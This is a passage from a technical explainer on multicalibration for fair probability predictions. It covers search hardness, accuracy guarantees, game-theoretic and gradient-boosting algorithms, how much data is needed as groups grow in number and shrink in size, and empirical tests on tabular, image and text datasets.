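Each multiaccuracy correction applies to a whole group instead of a slice, so multiaccuracy needs fewer corrections, of order $1/(\alpha^2\gamma)$. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.01$, that is of order 10,000, compared with a million for multicalibration.

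Requiring calibration over the whole population as well removes some of multiaccuracy's weaknesses. In the last row of the table, each of the four cells has a different score, so an ordinary recalibration over the whole population would set each score to its cell's true rate.

### Why searching a large collection is hard

The slowest part of the algorithm is the search for a slice with a large gap. Checking groups one by one takes time proportional to their number, which is impractical for 63 million groups. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues asked when a faster search is possible and found that the problem is equivalent to weak agnostic learning, which computer scientists had already studied.

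An agnostic learner receives labelled examples and a class of yes-or-no rules, and must find a rule that predicts the labels almost as well as the best rule in the class, without assuming that any of them predicts the labels well. A weak agnostic learner only has to return a rule whose correlation with the labels is above some number $\tau$, and only when some rule in the class has a correlation above a larger number $\rho$. Here a rule's answers are written as +1 and −1, the labels lie between −1 and 1, and correlation is the average of answer times label. The returned rule may come from outside the class.

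To use such a learner, the search labels everyone in one score range with half the difference between their score and their outcome, and labels everyone else 0. At the start of the four-cell run, the average label is +0.05 in A and −0.05 in B, so a rule that outputs +1 for members of A and −1 for everyone else has a correlation of 0.05 with the labels. In general, if the score range as a whole is calibrated, the size of the correlation for a group equals its slice's share of the population times the size of the gap, and the sign depends on the gap's direction. A learner that detects correlations of this size, with the labels or with their negatives, will therefore find one whenever a large gap exists.

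The rule it returns may not correspond to any group in the collection, but it is still usable because shifting scores slightly in the direction the rule indicates also lowers the mean squared distance to $p^*$. The proof that the algorithm stops works as before. But the correlations can be tiny. With $\alpha = \lambda = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.01$, the smallest slice has a share of 0.0001, and a gap of 0.1 there gives a correlation of only 0.00001.

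Hébert-Johnson and colleagues also prove the converse. Suppose one of a set of rules is correlated with some labels, and a predictor of those labels is multicalibrated on the groups that the rules define. If the labels in one of these groups average well above zero, calibration forces the scores there to be well above zero too. Predicting +1 for positive scores and −1 for negative ones then gives a rule that is correlated with the labels. Any fast method for multicalibration would therefore also be a fast method for weak agnostic learning.

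Computer scientists consider agnostic learning very hard in general. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, the time needed for multicalibration must, for some collections of groups, grow at least as fast as some fixed power of the number of groups. This is a worst-case result, so fast searches may still exist for particular collections, and some search methods may usually work on real data, though without a guarantee.

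*How Global Calibration Strengthens Multiaccuracy* (2025) uses the same framework to compare the weaker requirements. It proves that a multiaccurate predictor cannot in general be turned into a weak agnostic learner, even when the best rule in the class has a correlation of 1/2 with the labels. But if the predictor is also calibrated over the whole population, it yields a strong agnostic learner, which does almost as well as the best rule. Researchers had previously derived such results only from full multicalibration.

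### Why accuracy need not suffer

Unlike many fairness requirements, multicalibration need not make a model's predictions less accurate, because the true probabilities satisfy it for any collection of groups, and each correction moves the scores closer to those probabilities.

The effect on an existing model is easiest to see when calibration is exact. Let $h$ be the model's score, and include the people at each value of $h$ as a group in the collection. Among people whose old score is $h$ and whose new score is $p$, the average true probability is then $p$. It follows that

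$$\mathbb{E}[(h-p^*)^2] - \mathbb{E}[(p-p^*)^2] = \mathbb{E}[(h-p)^2].$$

Replacing the old scores with the new ones reduces the mean squared error against the true probabilities by exactly the mean squared difference between the two sets of scores. In the four-cell run, both quantities are 0.035. The mean squared error against outcomes falls by the same amount, because the randomness of the outcomes adds equally to it before and after.

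With a tolerance of $\alpha$, the improvement could be smaller than the equation gives by up to $4\alpha + \lambda$. From this, Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that for any set of existing models, there is a multicalibrated predictor whose mean squared distance to $p^*$ exceeds that of the best model in the set by less than $6\alpha$.

That guarantee is useful only for small tolerances. If $\alpha$ is 0.1, it allows the distance to increase by 0.6, even though the distance is never above 0.25 when everyone gets a score of 0.5. The proof that the algorithm stops is more reassuring. It shows that if the algorithm starts from the existing model's scores and its estimates are accurate enough, every correction brings the scores closer to $p^*$, and only the final averaging within score ranges can move them away. Neither argument covers other measures of performance, such as how well the scores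 rank people, or applies if the algorithm overfits its sample.

### Multicalibration as a game

Researchers later developed many other algorithms for multicalibration, each with its own proof. Haghtalab, Jordan and Zhao (2023), in *A Unifying Perspective on Multicalibration*, derive most of them from a single repeated game. In each round, a learner proposes a predictor, and an adversary names a group $S$, a score range $v$ and a direction, +1 for scores that are too high or −1 for scores that are too low. The learner's cost is

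$$\pm\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\mathbf{1}\{x \in S,\ p(x) \in v\}\,(p(x) - y)\bigr],$$

which is the slice's population share times the amount by which its average score is wrong in the named direction. The true probabilities have a cost of zero whatever the adversary names. If no choice by the adversary costs the learner more than $\varepsilon$, the predictor is multicalibrated with a population-weighted tolerance of $\varepsilon$.

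The players can use strategies from online learning theory. Over many rounds, the average loss of a no-regret strategy comes close to that of the best single choice in hindsight. One such strategy, Hedge, gives each option a weight and lowers the weights of options that lead to high losses.

In one version of the game, the adversary always picks the worst slice, and the learner runs Hedge separately for every possible record. Each time the adversary picks a slice, the log-odds of everyone in it move by a fixed step. A step of 0.2, for example, lowers a score of 0.30 to 0.26. Since the true probabilities would have had zero loss, the no-regret property pushes the learner's average loss towards zero. That loss is the average of each round's worst error, so at least one round must have produced a predictor whose worst error is small. The algorithm tests the predictors on further data and keeps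 the best one. Haghtalab and colleagues note that this algorithm is similar to the 2017 one.

If the adversary also runs Hedge, it keeps a weight on every combination of group, score range and direction and doesn't need to find the worst slice. Each round then uses only one new person's outcome, which saves data. However, the guarantee applies only to an average over rounds. To score someone, the lender has to pick a round at random and use its predictor, so two applicants with identical records can receive different scores.

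Randomisation can also make the guarantee very weak. Haghtalab and colleagues describe a population with two equally common kinds of people, whose true probabilities are 0 and 1. One predictor gives them scores of 0 and 0.5, and another gives them 0.5 and 1. If one of the predictors is chosen at random for each person, the scores are calibrated overall, because 0.5 goes equally often to each kind. Yet neither predictor is calibrated on its own, since everyone who gets 0.5 has a true probability of 1 under the first predictor and 0 under the second.

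In a third version, the learner sees the adversary's weights before choosing its scores. It can then randomize its scores to keep its expected loss low whatever the outcome. This works even when people arrive one at a time and their outcomes follow no fixed pattern, and it reproduces an existing algorithm for that setting.

For yes-or-no outcomes, the version with a worst-slice adversary needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ rounds. This bound is not directly comparable to $1/(\alpha^4\gamma)$, because $\varepsilon$ is a population-weighted tolerance, whereas $\alpha$ limits the gap within each slice. When $\lambda = \alpha$, $\varepsilon$ would have to be as low as $\alpha^3\gamma$ to ensure a gap of at most $\alpha$ in even the smallest slice covered by the original definition. The bound would then be of order $1/(\alpha^6\gamma^2)$, which is larger than $1/(\alpha^4\gamma)$.

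Haghtalab and colleagues offer a variant that protects small groups better than population weighting alone does. The tolerance for a group's error, weighted by its share of the population, is $\varepsilon$ times the square root of that share. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, a group with 1% of the population could have a per-member error of up to 0.1 in a single score range. They can also give every group the same per-member tolerance, but this assumes that the developer can collect data from each group separately.

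### Gradient boosting without a list of groups

All of these algorithms need a list of groups, or at least a way to search one. Tax, Haimovich and colleagues (2025) report in *MCGRAD* that engineers at Meta often struggled to write such a list. They could name attributes that mattered, such as age and country, but not which combinations to protect. MCGrad, which Tax and colleagues developed at Meta, needs only the attributes.

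MCGrad uses gradient-boosted decision trees, a standard machine-learning method. A decision tree splits people into groups, called leaves, by a series of questions, such as whether they are over 60, and gives everyone in the same leaf the same adjustment. Boosting adds many small trees one at a time, fitting each to the errors left by the earlier ones. MCGrad gives the trees one extra attribute, the person's current score, so a leaf might contain people over 60 in one country who currently score between 0.3 and 0.4. Such a leaf is a slice in the earlier sense, and training finds it by searching for places where the scores are wrong.

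Let $p_0$ be the original score and $p_1$ the score after one round of boosting. If boosting has fully minimised the log loss, then on the training data

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[t(x, p_0(x))\,(y - p_1(x))\bigr] = 0$$

for every tree $t$ that the method could have added. This is almost multicalibration, except that the trees define the slices by the old scores $p_0$ while the errors are those of the new scores $p_1$. People who shared an old score may now have different ones, and new slices may be miscalibrated.

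MCGrad therefore runs another round with $p_1$ as the extra attribute, then another with $p_2$, and so on. Once a further round no longer changes the scores, the condition becomes multicalibration. In the four-cell population, the trees could split on both group and age from the start, so they could separate all four cells without anyone listing them.

In MCGrad, the possible trees take the place of the collection of groups. By default, each tree has at most five leaves, so at most four splits lead to any leaf. A score range with both a lower and an upper limit uses two of these splits, which leaves at most two for other attributes. Searching a rich collection is therefore still difficult. MCGrad uses a fast method that looks for promising splits one at a time, but this method isn't guaranteed to find the worst slice.

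Repeated boosting can easily overfit, so MCGrad has two main safeguards. It sets aside part of the data and stops when another round would increase the log loss there. If even the first round would do so, it keeps the original scores. It also requires the sum of $p(1-p)$ in each leaf to be at least 20, where $p$ is a person's score. This takes 80 people if everyone in the leaf scores 0.5, and about 2,000 if everyone scores 0.01. Without such a limit, a tree could isolate a few low-scoring people who all happened to have an outcome of 0 and push their scores towards zero.

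Tax and colleagues use Guy and colleagues' noise-scaled metric to measure the error that MCGrad should reduce. For groups with similar scores, this metric is the same compromise as the square-root variant of the game.

Tax and colleagues proved that the multicalibration error on the training data is small if boosting works well within each round and the scores barely change from one round to the next, but they did not prove that the changes shrink to zero. Haimovich, Linder and colleagues (2026) proved that they do in *On the Convergence of Multicalibration Gradient Boosting*, with an argument much like the one for the original algorithm. Each round lowers the training loss by at least a constant times the squared change in the scores. The loss cannot fall below zero, so the squared changes have a finite sum, and the smallest change in $T$ rounds is at most of order $1/\sqrt{T}$. The bound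 on the multicalibration error shrinks at the same rate, so halving the bound takes four times as many rounds.

The proof assumes that boosting comes close to the best possible combination of trees in every round, that its steps are small enough, and that the scores stay away from 0 and 1. Its guarantee applies to the best of the $T$ rounds, which may not be the last. Haimovich and colleagues found that early stopping was necessary on data the algorithm had not trained on, so running more rounds to reduce the training error can make the predictor worse for new people.

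## How much data does multicalibration need as groups multiply and shrink?

Every multicalibration algorithm corrects scores using outcome rates estimated from a sample, so it can overfit if the sample is too small. Theorists therefore study how many labelled people (those whose outcomes are known) are enough to guarantee a small error for everyone else. The amount of data needed depends heavily on the size of the groups but only slightly on their number.

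### The floor set by the smallest group

The standard error of an estimated proportion shrinks with the square root of the number of people, so estimating a group's outcome rate to within $\alpha$ takes about $1/\alpha^2$ of its members. If the group's share of the population is $\gamma$, a random sample must contain about

$$\frac{1}{\alpha^2\gamma}$$

people to include that many. With $\alpha = 0.05$, this is 4,000 people for a group with a 10% share and 40,000 for a group with a 1% share.

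No algorithm can avoid this data requirement. A group's per-member error is at least the difference between its average score and its outcome rate, so if a predictor's error in the group is small, its average score there is a close estimate of that rate. A developer who can sample the group directly needs only 400 people at $\alpha = 0.05$, whatever the group's share.

Checking calibration at each score takes more data. Shabat, Cohen and Mansour (2020), in *Sample Complexity of Uniform Convergence for Multicalibration*, consider slices that hold at least a fraction $\psi$ of a group whose share of the population is at least $\gamma$. They prove that measuring the gap in such slices to within $\epsilon$ takes at least on the order of $1/(\epsilon^2\gamma\psi)$ people, because a method that needed fewer could also identify a slightly biased coin from fewer tosses than that task requires. For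 slices that hold a tenth of a group, the two figures above rise to 40,000 and 400,000.

### Why the number of groups enters through a logarithm

By Hoeffding's inequality, the outcome rate among $m$ sampled members of a group is more than $\alpha$ away from the true rate with probability at most $2e^{-2m\alpha^2}$. With $K$ groups, the probability that at least one estimate is that far off is at most the sum of the $K$ separate probabilities. This is the union bound, and it holds even if the groups overlap. To keep the total below $\delta$, it is enough to have

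$$m \ge \frac{\ln(2K/\delta)}{2\alpha^2}$$

members of each group. With $\alpha$ and $\delta$ both at 0.05, a single group needs about 740 members, and 1,000 groups need about 2,120 each. The 63 million groups defined by four attributes need about 4,330 each. Every extra 200 members per group divides the chance of a bad estimate by about 2.7, so the sample can support 2.7 times as many groups.

The argument works only if the groups are fixed before anyone looks at the outcomes. Multiaccuracy meets this condition because its algorithm compares averages only over whole groups. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that multiaccuracy needs on the order of $\log|C|/(\alpha^2\gamma)$ labelled people, where $|C|$ is the number of groups. Up to logarithmic factors, this matches the lower bound for a single group.

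### The cost of reusing data

Multicalibration does not meet the condition, because each correction changes who is in each slice. A correction that fits a chance pattern can move people who happened to have good outcomes into a higher score range, where those same outcomes make their new scores look right.

The safest remedy is to collect a fresh sample for every correction, but this takes an enormous amount of data. Suppose the width of the score ranges equals the tolerance $\alpha$. The smallest slice covered by the 2017 definition then makes up $\alpha^2\gamma$ of the population. Estimating its outcome rate to within $\alpha$ takes on the order of $1/(\alpha^4\gamma)$ people, and the number of corrections may be just as large.

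Hébert-Johnson and colleagues' noisy replies let the algorithm use one sample throughout. Replies that a guess is close enough reveal almost nothing about the sample, so the algorithm can check a huge number of slices as long as few of them need correcting. The resulting bound, from the 2018 version of their paper, is on the order of

$$\frac{\log|C|}{\alpha^{5.5}\,\gamma^{1.5}}.$$

The table compares these approaches, leaving out constants and the factor $\log|C|$.

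| Approach | Labelled people | With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.01$ |
|---|---|---|
| Slices fixed in advance | $1/(\alpha^4\gamma)$ | 1 million |
| One sample with noisy replies | $1/(\alpha^{5.5}\gamma^{1.5})$ | 320 million |
| Fresh sample for every correction | $1/(\alpha^8\gamma^2)$ | 1 trillion |

In this example, choosing the slices adaptively costs about 300 times as much data as checking a fixed list, even with the noisy replies.

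### Choosing from a fixed set of predictors

A developer can also make the union bound apply by fixing the possible predictors in advance. If there are $|H|$ of them, $|C|$ groups and score ranges of width $\lambda$, then there are only $|H||C|/\lambda$ slices that could ever matter. Shabat and colleagues prove that a sample of

$$\frac{8}{\epsilon^2\gamma\psi}\,\ln\frac{8\,|C|\,|H|}{\delta\lambda}$$

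people is enough for every measured gap to be within $\epsilon$ of the true one, with probability at least $1-\delta$. This property, called uniform convergence, holds for all the predictors at once. The developer can then train with any method, or trade calibration against other goals, and still trust the measured gaps.

Suppose a lender chooses among 1,000 predictors and wants to measure calibration gaps to within 0.05, with 95% confidence, in ten score ranges. If the smallest group is a tenth of the population and each score range contains at least a tenth of each group, the lender needs data on about 6.0 million people for 100 groups. With 10,000 groups, it needs 7.5 million. With 100 groups, the smallest of which is only 1% of the population, it needs 60 million.

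Uniform convergence ensures that the lender will find out if none of the predictors is well calibrated, but it does not guarantee that any of them is. The bound also grows with $\log|H|$, which can be large. The 2017 algorithm can produce a different predictor for every possible sequence of corrections, so its $\log|H|$ is roughly proportional to the number of corrections. Putting this into the formula gives $1/(\alpha^8\gamma^2)$, the same as with fresh samples. Shabat and colleagues' bound has better powers of $\epsilon$ and $\gamma$ than the 2018 one, but it is an improvement only for a developer with a limited set of predictors.

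### How the data needed grows with accuracy

None of these results established the smallest sample that any algorithm would need. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* determined how that minimum depends on the tolerance $\varepsilon$, which here limits the population-weighted ECE of the worst group. Ignoring logarithmic factors, plain calibration and multicalibration for a fixed collection of groups both require about $\varepsilon^{-2}$ people. If the number of groups may grow as $\varepsilon$ shrinks, even slowly, the requirement rises to about $\varepsilon^{-3}$. At $\varepsilon = 0.01$, that is an increase from about 10,000 people to about a million.

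The difference comes from how many distinct scores the predictor has to use. Plain calibration requires only one score, the base rate, and estimating it to within $\varepsilon$ takes data on about $1/\varepsilon^2$ people.

With a fixed collection, a developer can sort people into cells according to exactly which groups they belong to, and give each cell its own estimated outcome rate. In a sample of $n$ people, the estimate for a cell with population share $w_c$ is off by about $1/\sqrt{nw_c}$. For $M$ cells, the population-weighted error is therefore at most about

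$$\sum_c w_c\,\frac{1}{\sqrt{nw_c}} = \sum_c\sqrt{\frac{w_c}{n}} \le \sqrt{\frac{M}{n}},$$

so $M/\varepsilon^2$ people are enough. Since $k$ groups produce at most $2^k$ cells, the requirement grows only as $\varepsilon^{-2}$ when $k$ is fixed. But $2^k$ quickly becomes impractically large as $k$ grows.

An algorithm can avoid estimating each cell separately by using only about $1/\varepsilon$ evenly spaced scores. Rounding to these scores adds an error of order $\varepsilon$, and estimating the outcome rate at each one takes about $1/\varepsilon^2$ people, or $1/\varepsilon^3$ in total. This method takes less data when there are more than about $1/\varepsilon$ cells. The 630 overlapping groups from the start, built from sex, ethnicity, age and income, have only 240 cells, so estimating each cell separately takes less data once $\varepsilon$ is below about 0.004.

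*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* uses the population described earlier to prove that some collections require $\varepsilon^{-3}$. In this population, $m$ equally common kinds of people have steadily rising true probabilities, and a hidden pattern shifts each kind's probability up or down by an amount of order $1/m$. The proof has three steps.

1. Because the probabilities rise steadily, any given score is too low for all kinds above some cut-off and too high for all kinds below it. Combinations of a small number of groups can approximate every such cut-off, so a predictor with a small error in these groups must be close to the true probabilities on average.
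2. Any two of the possible patterns differ for a substantial fraction of the kinds. A predictor whose average distance from the true probabilities is well below $1/m$ therefore reveals which pattern is the real one.
3. Detecting a shift of size $1/m$ in one kind's outcome rate takes about $m^2$ people of that kind. There are $m$ kinds, so identifying the pattern takes about $m^3$ people in total.

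Up to a logarithmic factor, $m$ can be as large as $1/\varepsilon$, which gives $\varepsilon^{-3}$. The number of groups in the construction grows only as a power of $\log(1/\varepsilon)$.

By the same measure, the original algorithm needs about $\varepsilon^{-7}$ people, and several algorithms from 2022 and 2023 need about $\varepsilon^{-4}$. At $\varepsilon = 0.01$, that is about 100 trillion people for the original algorithm and 100 million for the later ones, compared with the optimal one million.

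The first algorithm to reach the optimal rate chooses scores at random. *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction* (Noarov and Roth, 2026) removes the randomness without needing more data. If every record is rare, a developer can make the random choices once and keep them, because the resulting errors average out over many records. If a record is common, the sample gives a fairly precise estimate of its outcome rate. To handle the cases in between, Noarov and Roth calculate a confidence interval for each record's outcome rate, which is narrower for more common records, and allow only scores near that interval.

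Their method needs on the order of

$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon^3} + \frac{\log|C|}{\varepsilon^2}$$

people. Lu, Noarov and Roth (2026), in *Calibrated Multiaccuracy*, give this as the optimal rate for all but very small collections. The number of groups appears only in the second term, which at $\varepsilon = 0.01$ would not equal the first until there were about $10^{43}$ groups.

Lu and colleagues also show that less data is needed under a weaker requirement, where a predictor only has to be multiaccurate and calibrated over the whole population. The first term then falls to $\varepsilon^{-2.5}$, or 100,000 people at $\varepsilon = 0.01$. Reaching this rate requires some randomness in the scores. For predictors that always give identical records the same score, the optimal rate is between this rate and the one for full multicalibration, unless the collection of groups is enormous.

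### From population-weighted to per-member error

A population-weighted tolerance of $\varepsilon$ allows a group with share $\gamma$ to have a per-member error of $\varepsilon/\gamma$. To guarantee a per-member error of at most $\alpha$, a developer who relies on the $\varepsilon^{-3}$ result must set $\varepsilon = \alpha\gamma$, so the sample size becomes

$$\frac{1}{(\alpha\gamma)^3}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.05$, this is 8 million people if the smallest group has a 10% share and 8 billion if it has a 1% share. Making the smallest group ten times smaller multiplies the data needed by 1,000, but multiplies the minimum for a single outcome rate by only ten.

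These worst-case figures come from a crude conversion and overstate how much data small groups need. The conversion gives every group the same weighted tolerance, so protecting a 1% group requires an error of at most 0.0005 in the whole population, where 0.05 would be enough. The 2018 bound covers per-member error directly and grows only as $\gamma^{-1.5}$. Ignoring constants, for 1,000 groups and $\alpha = 0.05$, it is lower than the converted figure whenever the smallest group's share is below about 0.2%.

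The proof of the $\varepsilon^{-3}$ upper bound suggests a much smaller figure. On the sample, the algorithm keeps the total error in each slice to roughly the square root of the number of people in it, so small groups have small totals. With about $1/\alpha$ different scores, a group with $\gamma n$ members in the sample has a per-member error of order

$$\alpha + \frac{1}{\sqrt{\alpha\gamma n}}.$$

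The second term falls to $\alpha$ when $n$ reaches $1/(\alpha^3\gamma)$, which is 80,000 people for the 10% group and 800,000 for the 1% group.

This is an estimate, not a guarantee, because the last step of the proof, which extends the result from the sample to the population, allows the same margin of error for every group regardless of size. But some collections of groups need at least this much data, apart from logarithmic factors. If the population from the lower-bound proof makes up a fraction $\gamma$ of a larger one, only that fraction of the sample is informative, and the algorithm still needs about $1/\alpha^3$ people from the smaller population.

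### People who arrive one at a time

A forecaster may have to score people one at a time, with outcomes that follow no fixed pattern. *Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* proves that in this setting the total error over $T$ people must grow at least as fast as $T^{2/3}$, apart from logarithmic factors, which matches the best known algorithms. After a million people, the total is about 10,000, or 0.01 per person. Reaching an average error of $\varepsilon$ therefore takes about $\varepsilon^{-3}$ people, the same as when learning from a random sample.

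The exponent comes from a trade-off between rounding and noise. Suppose a forecaster knows each person's true probability and rounds it to one of $m$ values. Rounding contributes up to about $T/m$ to the total error. About $T/m$ people receive each value, and their outcomes deviate from their expected total by about $\sqrt{T/m}$, so noise contributes about $\sqrt{mT}$ over all $m$ values. The two contributions are equal when $m$ is about $T^{1/3}$, which makes the total error of order $T^{2/3}$.

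A forecaster can slightly reduce plain calibration error by deliberately giving wrong scores that cancel earlier errors. Three groups are enough to prevent this if membership can depend on the score. The first contains people whose scores are well above their true probabilities, the second those whose scores are well below, and the third those whose scores are about right. Deliberate overestimates and underestimates then build up in separate groups and cannot cancel, while accurate scores still leave the usual noise. Groups defined only by people's attributes can have the same effect, but the proof needs about $(\log T)^3$ of them.

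### When nobody can list the groups

The algorithms with the best rates go through the groups one by one, which is impractical for very large collections. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (Okoroafor, 2026) studies algorithms that can find groups only through an empirical risk minimisation (ERM) oracle, a search procedure that takes weighted examples and returns the group that fits them best. The results depend on the collection's VC dimension $d$, the size of the largest set of people that the groups can divide in every possible way. For a finite collection, $d$ is at most the base-2 logarithm of the number of groups.

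Okoroafor's algorithm, which searches for groups rather than listing them, needs on the order of $d/\varepsilon^3$ people. Earlier algorithms of this kind needed at least $\varepsilon^{-7}$. An algorithm that can list the groups needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon^3 + d/\varepsilon^2$. For the 63 million groups defined by four attributes, $d$ is at most 25. At $\varepsilon = 0.01$, Okoroafor's algorithm would therefore need up to about 25 million people, and one that lists the groups would need up to about 1.25 million.

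Okoroafor proves that an algorithm limited to a reasonable number of searches needs this extra data when $d$ is at least about $1/\varepsilon$. For the four-attribute groups, $d$ is below that level, so a better search-based algorithm may exist for them. The proof uses collections with hidden structure that an algorithm can discover only through the oracle, so a developer who knows how the groups are defined may need less data.

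Auditing can be computationally harder than learning in this setting. An auditor needs on the order of $(d+m)/\varepsilon^2$ people to estimate the multicalibration error of a finished predictor that uses $m$ different scores. For $1/\varepsilon$ scores, this is the same order as learning with a list of groups. But the auditor must find one group whose absolute gaps add up to a large total over all the scores, without knowing which gaps are positive. Okoroafor proves that even approximating this error can be NP-hard for collections in which each ERM search is fast, which means that probably no fast method exists for them.

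### The number and size of groups compared

The next table varies the number of groups $K$ and the smallest share $\gamma$ separately, with $\alpha = 0.05$. The "outcome rates only" column gives the sample size at which the smallest group has, on average, enough members to estimate every group's outcome rate to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. The other columns are for full multicalibration with a per-member error of order 0.05. They leave out constants, so they show how the requirement grows, not how many people a developer should recruit. The estimate is $1/(\alpha^3\gamma) + \ln K/(\alpha^2\gamma)$, and the converted worst case uses the optimal rate with $\varepsilon = \alpha\gamma$.

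| Groups | Smallest share | Outcome rates only | Estimate | Converted worst case | 2018 bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 12,000 | 89,000 | 8.1 million | 1.0 billion |
| 1,000 | 10% | 21,000 | 108,000 | 8.3 million | 3.1 billion |
| 1,000,000 | 10% | 35,000 | 135,000 | 8.6 million | 6.3 billion |
| 1,000 | 1% | 212,000 | 1.1 million | 8.0 billion | 99 billion |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 2.1 million | 11 million | 8.0 trillion | 3.1 trillion |

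Going from 10 groups to a million of the same size multiplies the data requirement by at most six. Shrinking the smallest group from 10% of the population to 0.1% multiplies it by at least 100, and by a million in the converted worst case. An auditor who splits a population into 1,000 equal groups instead of 10 has both more groups and smaller ones. The data needed for the outcome rates alone rises about 177-fold, with a factor of 100 from the smaller groups and less than 2 from their greater number.

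## Does multicalibration improve real models?

Real datasets are often much smaller than multicalibration theory requires, and ordinary training may leave little error to correct. Hansen and colleagues ran the first broad test of whether multicalibration helps in practice. They trained models on nine datasets and ran multicalibration algorithms more than 45,000 times, with many settings. Each dataset had roughly 10 to 20 overlapping groups, none smaller than 0.5% of the data. The main measure was the largest per-member smooth ECE in any group.

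They tested the original 2017 algorithm and the later algorithms based on a repeated game. For comparison, they also tested each model unchanged and with older recalibration methods. One of these, Platt scaling, converts old scores into new ones with an S-shaped curve that has two adjustable parameters. Another, isotonic regression, is more flexible because it can use any curve that never decreases. Both methods use only the score, so two people with the same score get the same new score regardless of their groups. They can still reduce group errors if the model is wrong in the same way across groups, such as by being overconfident in all of them.

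### Results on tabular data

Five of the datasets were tables with between 11,000 and 196,000 rows. ACS Income records whether Californian adults earn more than $50,000 a year, and HMDA records whether Texan mortgage applications succeed. Credit Default covers Taiwanese credit card holders, MEPS covers medical visits by American households, and Bank Marketing records the results of a Portuguese bank's sales calls.

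The table gives some of the worst-group errors. The multicalibration column shows the result from the better of the two types of algorithm. Accuracy is the share of yes-or-no predictions that are correct.

| Model and dataset | Ordinary training | Isotonic regression | Multicalibration | Accuracy before | Accuracy after multicalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, MEPS | 0.086 | 0.089 | 0.076 | 0.864 | 0.864 |
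| Random forest, ACS Income | 0.046 | 0.048 | 0.047 | 0.819 | 0.818 |
| Neural network, HMDA | 0.092 | 0.071 | 0.065 | 0.824 | 0.829 |
| Logistic regression, HMDA | 0.101 | 0.087 | 0.040 | 0.827 | 0.830 |
| Naive Bayes, HMDA | 0.165 | 0.116 | 0.059 | 0.808 | 0.817 |
| Naive Bayes, Credit Default | 0.137 | 0.057 | 0.049 | 0.807 | 0.781 |
| Support vector machine, ACS Income | 0.135 | 0.146 | 0.063 | 0.784 | 0.615 |

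Neural networks, random forests and logistic regression usually had fairly low worst-group errors without any post-processing. On most datasets, multicalibration reduced these errors by about 0.01 or less, if at all. HMDA was the main exception, with reductions of roughly 0.03 to 0.06. Hansen and colleagues suggest that it was a harder dataset, on which ordinary training left more miscalibration.

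Support vector machines, decision trees and naive Bayes models started with larger errors, and multicalibration almost always lowered them by at least 0.05. Isotonic regression often did nearly as well. The support vector machines were an extreme case, because Hansen and colleagues treated their yes-or-no predictions as scores of 1 and 0.

The accuracy figures make some of these improvements less impressive. On MEPS, Credit Default and Bank Marketing, the results for the 2017 algorithm are the same to three decimal places for all six kinds of model. Hansen and colleagues varied how much of the training data they reserved for multicalibration, up to 100%, and chose the settings with the lowest worst-group error on a separate validation sample. At 100% there was no data left to train a model, so everyone started with a score of 0.5. The most likely explanation for the identical results is that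 the chosen settings reserved all the training data for multicalibration.

The resulting predictor can be well calibrated without being informative. On Credit Default, its accuracy was 0.781, about the same as predicting that nobody defaults. Multicalibration therefore reduced the naive Bayes model's worst-group error on that dataset largely by replacing the model. On HMDA, however, multicalibration lowered the errors of naive Bayes and logistic regression and slightly raised their accuracy.

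### Held-out data and the smallest groups

Multicalibration normally needs data that the model has not trained on. A neural network often fits its training data so closely that its scores look calibrated there in every group, so the algorithm finds nothing to correct. But reserving data for post-processing leaves less for training. For neural networks on HMDA, Hansen and colleagues got the lowest worst-group error by reserving 40% of the training data and the highest accuracy by reserving 10%. Accuracy was about two percentage points lower with 40% reserved than with 10%.

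They also tried using the same data for both purposes. This lowered the worst-group error by 0.025 for one neural network, but it usually brought no improvement or did harm. On Credit Default, it raised the worst-group error of many models by 0.05 to 0.10.

Small groups are especially vulnerable to overfitting. The smallest group in Credit Default was married people over 60, with 225 members. Hansen and colleagues used 60% of each dataset for training and 20% each for validation and testing, so about 135 of them were in the training data. Reserving a fifth of that data for multicalibration leaves about 27 people from the group, or an average of fewer than three for each of the ten score ranges.

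The original algorithm exempts small slices, but this gives them little protection. At a tolerance of 0.1, the limit for exemption is 1% of the group, which is less than one person in a group of 27. The algorithm can therefore change the scores in a slice because of a single outcome.

The test data had the same problem. The Credit Default test set included about 45 married people over 60. If $p(1-p)$ averages 0.16, chance alone would produce an average gap of about 0.05 between their outcome rate and their average score. The neural network, random forest and logistic regression had worst-group errors of 0.051 to 0.061 on this dataset before post-processing. Even perfectly calibrated scores might have done no better, so the test could not reveal a small improvement.

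Hansen and colleagues report how much their results varied across five splits of the data into training and validation sets, but they used the same test set each time, so the reported variation leaves out the noise in the test outcomes. Using one test set makes the comparison between methods fairer, because every method is scored on the same outcomes, but it does not show whether a difference of 0.01 would persist with other people.

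Hansen and colleagues reached largely the same conclusions with a second collection of groups for each table. They also found that both types of algorithm needed extensive tuning. The best game-based version used at least 15 different settings across 30 combinations of model and table.

### Results on images and text

Multicalibration was more useful for larger models trained on images and text. The original algorithm lowered the worst-group error in five of six experiments. For a vision transformer used to detect tumours in images of lymph node tissue, the error fell from about 0.07 to 0.02. For a neural network that classified Amazon reviews as positive or negative, it fell from 0.094 to 0.047, but accuracy also fell, from 0.867 to 0.848.

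Sampling noise is unlikely to explain these changes. The smallest group of tissue images had about 760 of its 3,810 images in the test set, and the smallest group of reviews, those containing the word "exercise", had about 450. Even if $p(1-p)$ were 0.16, the standard deviation of the gap between average score and outcome rate would be under 0.02 in both groups. But the training and test data included images from the same hospitals and slides, so the tissue image result may not hold at a new hospital.

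Isotonic regression reduced the worst-group error in four of the six experiments. It helped much less than multicalibration on the Amazon reviews, where the error was 0.078, but more on a dataset of online comments. There, DistilBERT, a small language model from 2019, predicted whether each comment was toxic, and comments were grouped by the identities they mentioned. The worst-group error fell from 0.060 to 0.043 with the 2017 algorithm and to 0.032 with isotonic regression. The smallest group, comments that mentioned Black people, had about 1,700 comments in the test set.

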